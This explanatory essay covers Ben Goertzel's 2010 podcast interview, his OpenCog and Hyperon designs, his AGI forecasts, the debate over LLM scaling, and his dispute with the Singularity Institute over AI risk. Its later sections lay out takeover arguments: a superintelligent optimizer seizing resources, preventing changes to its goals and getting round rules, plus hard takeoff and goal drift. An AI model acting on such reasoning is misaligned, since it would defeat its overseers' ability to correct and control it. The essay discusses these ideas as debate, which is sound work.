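# Ben Goertzel's 2010 interview on Singularity 1 on 1, and how his and Nikola Danaylov's views have changed since

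## The 2010 interview and what survives of it

Ben Goertzel is an AI researcher and entrepreneur who has spent most of his career trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and reason across many kinds of task at about human level or above. In October 2010 he was a guest on *Singularity 1 on 1*, a podcast the blogger Nikola Danaylov had launched that year. They talked for about 40 minutes on subjects including Goertzel's route into the field, how long AGI would take, what it would need, how governments and others were funding AI research, and whether humanity would survive what came next.

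AGI contrasts with narrow AI, which does one job, such as filtering spam, and cannot apply that skill to another. Goertzel was lecturing on this contrast by 2009, and UX Magazine's *The path to singularity* credits him with helping to popularise the term. His biography at the Milken Institute, an economic think tank, gives the goal as general cognitive capability "at the human level and beyond", and the "beyond" connects AGI to the podcast's name.

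The technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which machines smarter than humans drive change too fast for people to predict. The usual reasoning is that a machine better than people at designing machines would design an even better one, which would do the same, and people would be less and less able to follow. Goertzel was describing the idea in public well before 2010. In IEET's *Artificial General Intelligence and the Singularity* (2006), he explained an AI-driven "historical discontinuity". Years later, in OGJRE's *AI Scientist Ben Goertzel Explains the Singularity to Joe Rogan*, he credited the word to his friend Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer and mathematician, and said the singularity need not be a single invention.

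Danaylov, who blogs and interviews under the nickname Socrates, wrote in show notes preserved in Play Podcasts' *Singularity.FM* that he would not be blogging or podcasting without *The Singularity Is Near*, a book by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil bases his version of the Singularity on steady exponential improvement in technology. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil*, he says he expects people to multiply their intelligence many millions of times by 2045.

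The show grew considerably after Goertzel's interview. In February 2013 Danaylov told a class of Toronto school students that he had about 50,000 visitors a month and more than half a million downloads. *Nikola Danaylov on Review the Future Podcast* (Danaylov, 2015) reposted a description of him as having interviewed 170 experts. The show still had its old name when a friend interviewed him in *Deconstructing Socrates and the Future of Singularity 1on1* (Danaylov, 2016). He now calls it Singularity.FM. By May 2026 it had more than 330 episodes, or roughly 340 hours of audio, according to Play Podcasts.

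### Goertzel in October 2010

Danaylov introduced Goertzel with a biography listing nine current posts. Goertzel was chief executive of Novamente, an AI software company, and of Biomind, which applied AI to biological data, and chief technology officer of Genescient, a drug company. He led OpenCog, his open-source AGI project. He was general chair of the AGI conference series and chaired Humanity+, a transhumanist organisation (transhumanists want people to use technology to overcome their biological limits). He was a research professor in a laboratory for brain-like intelligent systems at Xiamen University in China. He also advised Singularity University and the Singularity Institute.

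Goertzel had earlier taught in departments of mathematics, computer science and cognitive science in the United States, Australia and New Zealand. According to Reese in *Episode 103*, he then moved into software and founded Novamente in 2001. By the time of the interview he had published a dozen scientific books and nearly 90 technical papers.

Shapira notes in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER* that Goertzel had also done much of the organising that turned AGI into a recognisable research field, through books, workshops and conferences. The list of recorded talks on his own site includes AGI conferences in Memphis in 2008, Arlington in 2009 and Lugano in March 2010, and a talk on AI and ageing at the Singularity Summit in August 2010. Several of the earlier talks were about ethics, including one in 2008 on stages of ethical development in AGI systems and one in 2009 on whether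 sousveillance, in which ordinary people watch the watchers, was the best path to ethical AGI. So when Danaylov asked about survival, Goertzel would already have spent some years thinking about the subject.

Of the nine posts, the one at the Singularity Institute matters most for what came later. The institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was a research group associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI. Goertzel and Yudkowsky knew each other from an early circle of AGI enthusiasts that formed around two mailing lists, Extropians and SL4. Although Goertzel advised the institute, he soon attacked it in print over what he named its "Scary Idea", the claim that anyone who succeeds in building advanced AGI will very probably end the human race.

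Goertzel had also been more than an adviser to the institute. The introduction to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ben Goertzel* (2020) calls him a former director of research at MIRI. Reese's biography lists the same job under the institute's old name, but in the present tense and alongside his much later post at SingularityNET, his blockchain-based AI network, so someone probably copied an old line. Neither source dates the directorship. He was probably director first and adviser afterwards, since his title in October 2010 was adviser.

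*Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source* (Dambrot, 2011) still listed it the following June, in the biography printed above an interview. This may suggest that the quarrel did not immediately end the formal tie. The evidence is weak, though, because much of the wording matches the biography Danaylov had used eight months earlier, and people do not always update their biographies.

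### Episode 11

Danaylov, writing as Socrates (2010), posted the episode on 26 October 2010 in *Ben Goertzel on AI and the Singularity*. The conversation itself may be somewhat older. Technical difficulties had forced them to reschedule twice, and Danaylov thanked Goertzel for his patience. The episode runs 40 minutes, shorter than most later episodes of the show, which run about 45 to 90 minutes.

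Danaylov released the conversation as audio and video. Goertzel's list shows the video as three YouTube uploads from the same day, probably because YouTube then capped most uploads at fifteen minutes. Danaylov did not publish a transcript with it. Only his summary is available in writing, and it is one long sentence that lists the subjects but gives none of Goertzel's answers. Danaylov ended his notes for many later guests with a favourite quotation, but he included none for Goertzel.

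The episode's subtitle, "The Future Is Ours To Create", may not be Goertzel's own phrase. Danaylov often based titles on something a guest had said, but he also retitled episodes over the years, and Goertzel lists this one only as "Ben Goertzel on Singularity 1 on 1".

The summary begins with Goertzel's original interest in time travel and science fiction and his decision to start working on AGI. The closest recorded account of these comes from the documentary *Singularity or Bust*, whose director followed Goertzel around Hong Kong and Xiamen in the summer of 2009. Danaylov (2013) picked out his favourite lines from the film. In them, Goertzel says he began his career wanting to build starships and time machines, simulate immune systems, make people live forever and make thinking machines. He thought he could do it all at once, but it proved harder than he expected, and in his late twenties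 he put 80% of his time into the thinking machines. He very possibly told Danaylov much the same story in 2010, but this account comes from the film.

The next topics are the timeline for AGI and what Danaylov calls the "software vs hardware requirements for building it". The timeline depends on which requirement is holding AGI back. If it is computing power, a forecaster can estimate a date by extending the curve of falling hardware prices, which is roughly how Kurzweil reasons. If the missing piece is knowing what program to run, the curve is much less help, and the date depends on ideas and on how many people are paid to pursue them. Danaylov records that Goertzel evaluated the software and hardware requirements, but not which he thought was the bottleneck or what date, if any, he named.

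A related topic was funding for AI research in the United States and China. Goertzel was in a good position to compare the two countries because he ran American companies and held a post at a Chinese university, where he had worked on robotics and AI in 2009 with Hugo de Garis, another AGI researcher. It is not clear from the summary whether he told Danaylov that China was the better place to look for money.

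The last item in the notes is the singularity and "our chances of surviving it". The wording looks like Danaylov's. His notes on James Hughes, a sociologist who writes about transhumanism, have almost exactly the same phrase, and his notes on James Barrat, the author of a pessimistic book about AI, mention "our current chances of survival". He seems to have liked asking guests about this, so the line doesn't show whether Goertzel raised the danger himself or thought it was serious.

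The summary does not mention who should control AGI, and no other written record connects the subject with this interview. The two men may well have discussed it, since Danaylov introduces his list of topics with "such as" and Goertzel, who led an open-source AGI project, had an obvious opening to bring it up. Danaylov certainly asked about timelines and survival, and Goertzel answered, so a listener to the recording could find out what he said on those topics.

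### One interview, and two other items on the blog

Goertzel has been interviewed on the show once.

Goertzel appears to have been on the show only once, in episode 11. His name is in no other title from episodes 1 to 333, as listed in Singularity.FM's *Singularity Podcast* and the show's feeds. A title would not reveal a brief contribution to somebody else's episode, but Danaylov's blog has only one interview under its tag for Goertzel, and Goertzel's own list of recordings, which is partial and stops in August 2013, has no second entry for the show.

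This is a little surprising, because Danaylov often asked people back. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, has three episodes to himself (116, 177 and 226). Peter Voss, who like Goertzel was trying to build AGI, has two (142 and 144). De Garis got his own in episode 62. Goertzel did not return to the show, so any comparison with his later views has to draw on what he told other people.

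Two more posts have the Goertzel tag, but neither is an interview with him. The first is "Do We Need to Have a 'Future Day'?", an article of 28 September 2011 by Nikki Olson, a writer and researcher on the singularity. It reports remarks Goertzel made at a Humanity+ meeting in the virtual world Second Life, about a year after the podcast. He suggested a holiday about the future, since existing holidays all commemorate the past. His ideas included "Singularity Day", "Artilect War Day" (after the war de Garis predicts over whether to build godlike machines) and "Future Day". He thought a shared holiday could bring together groups already working on the future without making any of them feel it diluted their own mission.

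The second is Danaylov's post of 2 November 2013 about the film *Singularity or Bust*, which is easier to confuse with the interview. The film runs for 45 minutes by Danaylov's count and 48 by Goertzel's, close to the length of the interview, and covers some of the same topics. But the director, Raj Dye, shot his footage in 2009, more than a year before episode 11 came out. One viewer's notes, *“Singularity or Bust” full documentary*, begin with the claim that a positive singularity is possible in about ten years, then mention a Chinese province that was investing heavily in computer science. Both points would fit the gaps in Danaylov's summary of the interview, but they come from the film, and it is unclear from the notes who in it gave the ten-year figure.

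## How Goertzel proposes to build general AI, and how soon

Outside the 2010 interview, Goertzel has been fairly consistent about what AGI would need. He thinks faster computers are necessary and roughly determine when AGI will arrive, but that it also needs the right program. He wants that program to combine several kinds of AI working on one shared memory.

### OpenCog

*OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) traces the design back through two earlier systems. Webmind, in the late 1990s, was a population of software agents meant to spread over the internet, each doing part of the thinking. The computers of the time could not run it well enough. Novamente instead had one central store of knowledge and a set of processes that took turns working on it. In 2008 the team released large parts of Novamente as open-source code under the name OpenCog.

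The central store, the Atomspace, is a graph, meaning a set of nodes joined by links. OpenCog's developers call both nodes and links "Atoms". A link in an ordinary graph joins two nodes, such as "Tom" and "cat", but a link in the Atomspace can join any number of nodes and can also point to another link. Pointing to links lets the store hold statements about statements. For example, "Ann doubts that Tom is a cat" becomes a link from Ann to the link between Tom and cat. Atoms can also carry weights, for instance to record how likely a statement is.

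Four kinds of process then read from the Atomspace and write back to it.

- Logical inference combines existing statements into new ones. OpenCog's version, Probabilistic Logic Networks, gives each statement a strength (how probable it is) and a confidence (how much evidence stands behind that figure), so it can reason from premises that are only usually true.
- Evolutionary program search, in a component called MOSES, starts with a population of small programs, scores them on a task, keeps the better ones, varies them and repeats. It suits problems where a good answer is easy to recognise but hard to deduce.
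- Neural networks find patterns in raw data such as images and sound, and turn them into statements the other processes can use, such as "this shape is probably a cup".
- Attention allocation, in a component called ECAN, decides what deserves computing time. Atoms that prove useful gain importance and pass some of it to their neighbours, and the other processes work on the important Atoms first.

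The processes exchange intermediate results through the store. Suppose a neural network adds the statement that a cup is near the edge of a table. Attention allocation raises the importance of Atoms about cups, edges and falling. Inference can't determine whether the cup will fall because it lacks a rule. Program search then looks for a small program that predicts falls from past cases, and inference uses the program's output as a new premise.

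Goertzel uses the term "cognitive synergy" to mean that when one method gets stuck, another should help it. He and his colleagues take the idea from the human brain, which in their account moves a problem from one kind of memory to another when it gets stuck.

An invented example shows why the idea is attractive. Suppose a proof needs five steps and inference has 100 choices at each step, which makes 100⁵, or 10 billion, possible paths. If a neural network that has seen similar proofs can narrow each step to 10 plausible choices, inference has only 100,000 paths to search, one hundred-thousandth of the original number.

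The same example shows how synergy could fail. If the network keeps the right choice in its shortlist 90% of the time at each step, the right path is still available after all five steps only about 59% of the time. The network also has to use less computation than the search it saves. Whether synergy helps therefore depends on the methods and the problem, and a developer could test it by switching off the exchange between the methods and measuring how much worse the system does.

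### What Hyperon changes

By about 2020 OpenCog had become too slow and too hard to use. Two of its developers, Alexey Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov, had connected it to Torch, a standard library for neural networks, and found the combination inefficient because OpenCog ran far more slowly than the networks. This was a serious fault in a design that depends on different methods working together. The developers decided to rebuild OpenCog almost from scratch as Hyperon.

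Hyperon keeps the Atomspace, with a version that can spread over many machines. SingularityNET is meant to be one place to run it. The main novelty is a programming language, MeTTa. A MeTTa program is part of the Atomspace, and running it rewrites other parts. In one of Goertzel and colleagues' examples, the Atomspace holds the statements that Sam is a frog, Tom is a cat and Sophia is a robot. The query "$x is a robot", where $x is a blank, matches only the third statement, and the program returns a new expression about Sophia.

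A few lines of Python could do that too, but Hyperon can search, check and change a MeTTa program like any other knowledge, which it cannot do with Python code. It could in principle find and rewrite an inference rule that works badly. The team also wants to describe inference, program search and Hyperon's other methods mathematically as operations on the same graph, so that results pass between them with less translation.

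After some attempts in the 1990s, Goertzel had concluded that AGI researchers should probably resist inventing languages, because so many had spent their careers on the language and never got to the AGI. He defends inventing one for Hyperon on the grounds that the team had already built prototypes in other languages and knew what it needed.

### The forecasts

Goertzel has been predicting AGI for about twenty years, and his early predictions were conditional. The New Atlantis (2009) reported from that year's Singularity Summit that he had given a talk in 2006 called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity" and now had seven years left, with the caveat that people had to really try. His undated *FAQ about AGI, Singularity, Etc* distinguishes between having a great deal of money and not having it. He wrote the FAQ between 2008 and 2020, since it mentions OpenCog and refers to 2020 as in the future.

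Goertzel's later forecasts mostly drop the condition. Al-Sibai's *Artificial Superintelligence Could Arrive by 2027, Scientist Predicts* reported Goertzel's closing remarks at a 2024 summit in Panama. After the release of GPT-5 in 2025, he told Info-Tech Research Group in an interview that progress was "quite amazing". In January 2026 he wrote about the year ahead in Electronic Specifier's *Nine predictions for AI in 2026, from the father of AGI*, and his best guess for general AI at that time was reportedly 2027 or 2028. His latest forecast is from his debate with Shapira in the first half of 2026.

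| When | Wording | Condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006, updated 2009 | "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity"; by 2009, seven years left | If people really tried | The New Atlantis |
| About 2007 | "Human Level AGI in 10 Years If We Really, Really Try" (a talk title, as he recalls it) | In the title | Shapira |
| Between 2008 and 2020 | "sometime between 2020 and 2035" | "if there's no massive and well-done funding infusion" | Goertzel |
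| Same FAQ | "3-5 years from now" | "with a massive funding infusion orchestrated very intelligently" | Goertzel |
| 2024 | Most likely 2029 or 2030, possibly 2027 (reporter's paraphrase) | None reported | Al-Sibai |
| 2025 | Progress looks as it would "in the last few years before a breakthrough" | None | Info-Tech Research Group |
| January 2026 | AGI during 2026 is "possible, not probable, in my view, but totally possible" | Scaling current language models probably won't be enough | Electronic Specifier |
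| First half of 2026 | 2029, but "we might beat 2029 by a couple of years" and "It might be 2032 or something" | None; he thinks people are now really trying | Shapira |

Goertzel's default forecast has hardly moved. For a world that did not make an all-out effort, he predicted general AI between 2020 and 2035, and the middle of that range is 2027 or 2028, close to his later date of 2029. He also recalls agreeing with Kurzweil's 2029 date when Kurzweil published it in 2005. His 2016 date assumed an all-out, well-funded effort, which did not happen.

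Goertzel thought money was the obstacle, and that hundreds of millions of dollars, well spent, might buy adult-level AGI in three to five years. His colleagues were less sure. Eight months before the podcast, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reported a survey of specialists at the 2009 AGI conference. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014), the 21 respondents' median date for an even chance of AI passing a Turing test (holding a conversation that a judge cannot tell from a person's) was 2040. Their predictions moved by only a few years when they were asked to imagine $100 billion in extra funding, though a typo sometimes gave the figure as $1 billion.

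Goertzel's explanation to Shapira is that humanity did not try to build general AI until ChatGPT frightened the people who control the money. Spending did rise enormously afterwards, which gives his explanation some support. But the increase followed the success of a method he did not favour, so it is little evidence of what OpenCog would have done with the same budget in 2010.

The old condition also made Goertzel's early forecasts nearly impossible to refute, because if AGI did not arrive, he could say that nobody had really tried. He has now given up that explanation for the future, so he will need another if 2032 passes without AGI. The obvious one would be that the companies spent the money on the wrong architecture.

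### Why he thinks language models are not enough

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on an enormous quantity of writing to predict the next piece of text. ChatGPT and Claude both run on LLMs. Goertzel thinks LLMs have some use, and in *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network* he accepts that next-word prediction could in theory lead to superhuman intelligence with unlimited resources, but objects that nobody has them.

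His best argument, which he put to Shapira, is that an LLM's internal weights do not change with experience. The company that trains the model freezes them before release, though the model can still use information it is given. Continuing the training tends to cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new material overwrites old skills. Companies work around this by giving the model an external memory to consult. Goertzel thinks that makes commercial sense but is the wrong foundation for AGI, because a brain uses the same machinery to learn and act at the same time. For example, a person who has done a job for a year has changed in ways that a year of notes would not fully capture.

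He adds that LLMs are poor at checking their reasoning against reality, and that their creativity is a shallow recombination of what people fed into them. Developers attach other software to help with the checking, he says. For example, a model that writes mathematics does much better with a formal verifier, a program that checks each step of a proof. He also points to a leak of about 600,000 lines of code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as evidence of how much hand-built software surrounds the model. In his view, the companies are already moving towards hybrid systems but have not gone far enough.

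Goertzel and OpenAI disagree about which component should be the hub, according to TubeGraph's summary of an interview he gave to the podcaster Jim Rutt. In OpenAI's approach, the LLM is the hub and calls on other tools, while in Hyperon the Atomspace is the hub and an LLM is one of the tools. Goertzel described the LLM to Shapira as an "amazing knowledge oracle".

Other AI researchers have agreed with him. Fortune (2025) quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as ruling out human-level AI from "just scaling up LLMs", and reported that most academics in the field seemed to agree. However, that report dates from March 2025, and the field has changed a lot since then.

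### The case for scaled neural networks

Defenders of scaling don't have to claim that an LLM alone will become AGI. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, lists four sources of progress: training on more data, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), letting models think for longer, and building software around them so that they can act as agents. In March 2025 he predicted that all four would keep working through 2028. So far they have, and capabilities have grown faster than he, superforecasters and AI experts expected.

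METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, has the best-known measure of this progress. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then runs AI models on the same tasks. For each model, it fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as the human time rises. The model's time horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the doubling time of this horizon at about seven months from 2019 to 2025.

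The pace has since picked up. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with the roughly seven hours they would have reached at the old seven-month pace. Cotra had guessed 24 hours for the end of 2026, but by March, when she was working at METR, she already thought that much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

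In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in those human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 12 to about 62 hours.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks. This makes some of the early progress look less impressive, but it gives little reason to discount the recent progress, nearly all of which lies above 30 minutes.

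### Testing both sides

Goertzel's remark about creativity may have held up least well. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, which he leads, responds to claims that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is already AGI. It reports that OpenAI has disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model generated the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. The proof was still open to independent scrutiny when the society wrote in September 2026. If the proof holds up, it will be hard to call it shallow recombination, although mathematics is the field where a verifier can supply the grounding Goertzel says LLMs lack.

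His point about memory has held up better. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an agent must work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Memory mattered a great deal, as Goertzel would expect, but a modest change to the software around the model supplied it, and the LLM remained the hub. The AGI Society notes that there is no generally accepted test for AGI, and ARC-AGI-3's makers warn that a near-perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI.

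Judgement is a more serious gap. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's harder-to-score tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and rewarding a program that runs is much easier than rewarding a good choice of research question. This fits Goertzel's belief that something is missing, but does not show that the missing thing is an Atomspace. Kinniment and colleagues also found models improving on the hard-to-score tasks.

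AI also performs worse on real work than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared projections based on METR's trend with figures OpenAI and Google had published on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the projected time horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The projections were converted from another index of AI ability, so the gap is stronger evidence against extending METR's curve to messy work than against METR's own measurements.

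But LLM-based systems may already be speeding up the research that would fill these gaps. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR investigation at Anthropic, which estimated that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as they did up to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly. If it is right, Goertzel could be correct that AGI needs continual learning, and an LLM company could still build it first with its models' help.

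Hyperon has much less evidence behind it. In 2023, Goertzel and colleagues described it as a system in progress and listed its early demonstrations as potential ones. Goertzel told Shapira that his team and others had prototyped the capabilities LLMs lack, but prototypes of the separate parts are weak evidence that the whole system will work.

Other research gives some support to hybrids. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a small program-search system with no neural network. It scored 13.33% on the public version of ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, at a tiny fraction of a cent per task. Combined with a leading neural system, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, and they report that the pair beat either system alone. Cognitive synergy predicts this kind of gain, but the result covers only one type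 of puzzle and did not involve Hyperon.

Present evidence strongly favours scaling on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and the question is open elsewhere. Goertzel's view would be very hard to defend if an LLM with frozen weights and an ordinary external memory could learn an unfamiliar job over several months as well as a good new employee, including the parts that depend on judgement. The case for cognitive synergy would be weak if a well-funded Hyperon did no better with its processes connected than with them working separately.

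The case for scaling would be weaker if models' time horizons on checkable tasks grew to months but the models still could not design an evaluation that METR's staff would use. It would be weaker still if Hyperon beat an LLM agent with the same computing budget on work that neither had trained for. The success of a system that combined LLMs with symbolic tools would settle less, because both sides could claim it. It would then be useful to know which part the developers could remove without the system failing.

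## Whether advanced AI would probably destroy humanity

On 29 October 2010, three days after Danaylov posted the interview, Goertzel published *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, an essay on whether work like his was likely to kill everyone (Goertzel, 2010). Nothing in Danaylov's notes connects it with the interview. Goertzel was answering readers of his own blog. After he wrote about OpenCog there, people influenced by the Singularity Institute filled the comments with hopes that the project would fail. One compared going ahead without being 100% sure of safety to "committing the Holocaust".

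According to the full text, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) also carries, Goertzel became the Singularity Institute's director of research in 2008, when it helped to fund OpenCog. He gave up the title after the Singularity Institute lost interest in the project, but stayed on as an adviser.

### The argument and Goertzel's objections

The Scary Idea, as the essay defines it, covers any work towards advanced AGI without a design for "provably non-dangerous AGI". Goertzel had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had not found a clear argument that such work would probably end the human race, so he put one together from four claims:

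1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could soon drift into having little or no respect for them.
3. A hard takeoff, meaning a very fast rise from roughly human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI, is fairly likely once AGI is clever enough to improve itself, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
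4. Unless a hard takeoff starts from a provably friendly design, it will very probably produce an AGI that does not respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel agreed that the conclusion follows from the premises. He found the claim about random minds "reasonably plausible". Still, he wondered whether great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other minds, though he wasn't confident of that either.

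Goertzel doubted that human values are fragile, since they have changed throughout history and already take many forms. This does not fully answer the worry. As a reader replied to him on LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky founded, the main problem is that it is hard to give a machine even roughly human values, and programmers underestimate how hard. Leaving out one value could spoil the rest. In Jack Williamson's novel *The Humanoids*, for example, machines built to guard people from harm end up drugging them so that they cannot have harmful thoughts.

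Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible but would not estimate the odds. He thought one was very unlikely until an AGI had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very clever person. He expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual, so people would have some warning.

Goertzel doubted that anyone could prove an advanced AI would be safe. A proof about a program applies to the real world only under assumptions about physics, which scientists sometimes revise. Nobody knows how to turn "friendly" into a precise mathematical goal. He also suspected that any highly intelligent system with realistic computing resources would have to be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computation to build.

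Goertzel still agreed with Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, that in the worst case AGI could wipe out humanity, but he was more worried about "nasty humans" using early AGI for massive destruction. His plan was to build limited systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and study their ethics along with their thinking. Humanity would then use what it had learned to decide whether to go on, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over dangerous technologies.

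### What the odds would justify

Goertzel did not assign probabilities to the premises, but invented ones show how much the conclusion depends on them. Suppose the Scary Idea requires all four premises, and the probability of each assumes that the earlier ones are true. If each premise is 90% likely, the Scary Idea is about 66% likely. If each is 50% likely, it is about 6% likely.

The premises support one another, however. Someone who accepts that values are fragile and takeoff will be fast may be nearly certain that an unproven design would fail. If the first three claims each have a probability of 50% and the last is close to 100%, the combined probability is about 12%. These figures also cover only one route to disaster and leave out the malicious people Goertzel feared more.

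Even a 6% chance of killing everyone is large. With about 8 billion people alive, it is equivalent, on average, to 480 million deaths. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Goertzel recalls that Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute used this kind of reasoning in 2010, as a guest lecturer in a class he taught with his father at Rutgers University. Salamon first said that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity, and gave the random-minds argument. Goertzel replied that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. She then said that the risk was still not zero, and that with stakes so high it was better to be safe than sorry.

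Goertzel thought it was intellectually dishonest to say that advanced AI would almost certainly destroy humanity and then retreat to saying that the risk is not zero. He was right that the two claims are very different. But a non-zero risk may still justify caution if it is more than negligible.

His better reply is that people also die during a delay. In the 2010 essay he wrote that avoiding beneficial AGI because of speculative worries is closer to "killing my grandma". About 150,000 people die every day, or 55 million a year, so 480 million deaths would take just under nine years. Even if AGI would end all death the day it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, a delay shorter than that would save more lives than were lost during it, provided it removed the whole 6% risk. A longer delay would not, if only people now alive count. If future generations count too, extinction is far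 worse and the case for waiting is much stronger. Goertzel would add that people might destroy themselves with some other technology while they waited.

A LessWrong commenter warned about this sort of calculation. The economist Martin Weitzman had argued, about climate change, that allowing for doubt about the models can make the expected loss from a catastrophe infinite. Jim Manzi objected that this would justify spending everything on whichever risk people understood least, and the commenter gave killer vacuum cleaners as an example. So the case for caution needs some reason to think the probability of catastrophe is at least a few per cent, beyond the fact that nobody can rule it out.

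### The institute's better argument

The best replies on LessWrong did not rely on the argument about random minds. One commenter compared AGI to untested software. New programs nearly always have bugs, which programmers usually find by running the program. If running an AGI could set off a hard takeoff, there might be no second chance to test it. The machine might fix many of its own faults, but it would have no reason to fix a mistake in its goals, because it would judge every repair by the goals it already had. Another commenter argued that the target was so small that there was almost no chance of hitting it without a proof.

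Other readers were less absolute. One pointed out that there are many options between hoping for the best and waiting for a complete proof, and another that too much rigour could let a less careful team finish first. That seems right, and it makes the demand for proof much harder to defend as a practical rule.

Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, developed the argument in an exchange with Goertzel from January to May 2012. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), he suggests replacing "intelligence" with "optimization power", roughly an agent's ability to get the outcomes it prefers, whatever they are. He expects machines to have far more of this than people within a century or two. He argues that these machines will almost certainly pursue something other than what people want, because human wants are complicated and people do not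 fully know them.

The danger then comes from what the machine does to reach its goal. More resources help with almost any goal, and so does preventing anyone from changing the goal. Programmers could forbid particular actions, but a clever enough machine would see that it could do better by getting round the rules. Muehlhauser's example is a machine whose only goal is to solve the Riemann hypothesis, then a famous open problem in mathematics. It would be very good at this, "by whatever means necessary", and could take the resources people live on without hating anyone.

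According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what it ultimately wants, so a brilliant machine could have a trivial or terrible goal. Goertzel instead proposed an "Interdependency Thesis", which holds that in practice some goals are much likelier than others at a given level of intelligence, and that a superintelligence would be very unlikely to have a really stupid goal. He also noted that Bostrom claims only that certain intermediate goals are useful for a "wide range" of final goals, which might not include the goals of the machines people actually build.

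He was right about the "wide range", which is a much weaker claim than "nearly all". The Interdependency Thesis gives his case less support. One reader pointed out that some people happily devote years to the digits of pi, so intelligent minds can clearly have narrow interests. Even if great intelligence rules out stupid goals, the remaining goals may not be good for people. Understanding the universe is not a stupid goal, and a machine pursuing it might still have a use for the Earth's resources.

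Each man admitted a weakness in his own case. Muehlhauser said publicly that the Scary Idea was common at the institute, but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. Later that month, Sotala circulated a draft, *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default* (2012), that tried to supply one, focusing on how hard it would be for a machine to acquire human concepts. Goertzel had a strong intuition that OpenCog would turn out benevolent if people raised it properly, but he could fully defend by argument only the claim that it might.

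He also said that he would stop his work if someone gave him a rational argument that it would probably destroy humanity. His critics wanted a good argument that the work was safe before he went on. Neither argument was available, so this disagreement over the burden of proof explains much of the deadlock.

### What Goertzel conceded and added

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the institute's ideas to a much larger audience. In a long review with the same main title, Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, split the shared position of Bostrom and Yudkowsky into six claims. He tended to agree with four of them:

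- Superintelligence is very likely possible.
- Machines that improve themselves are a very likely way to get there.
- People would find it very hard to predict what such a machine would become.
- A human-level AGI that started with friendly goals and could modify itself freely would probably end up with different ones.

He partly agreed that its later goals would have little in common with human values, but mostly rejected the last claim, that this would quite likely end the human race.

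That is a larger concession than anything in the 2010 essay. By 2015 he expected an AGI's original goals to change and mainly denied that the change would be deadly. He suggested that the machine might go somewhere else and leave people alone. He also argued that even its distant descendants would not be random minds, because people would have built and taught the original. He accused Bostrom of repeatedly sliding from "possible" to "quite likely", and used the example of a person's head turning itself into a three-headed robotic chicken to show that the laws of physics permit things that are not at all likely.

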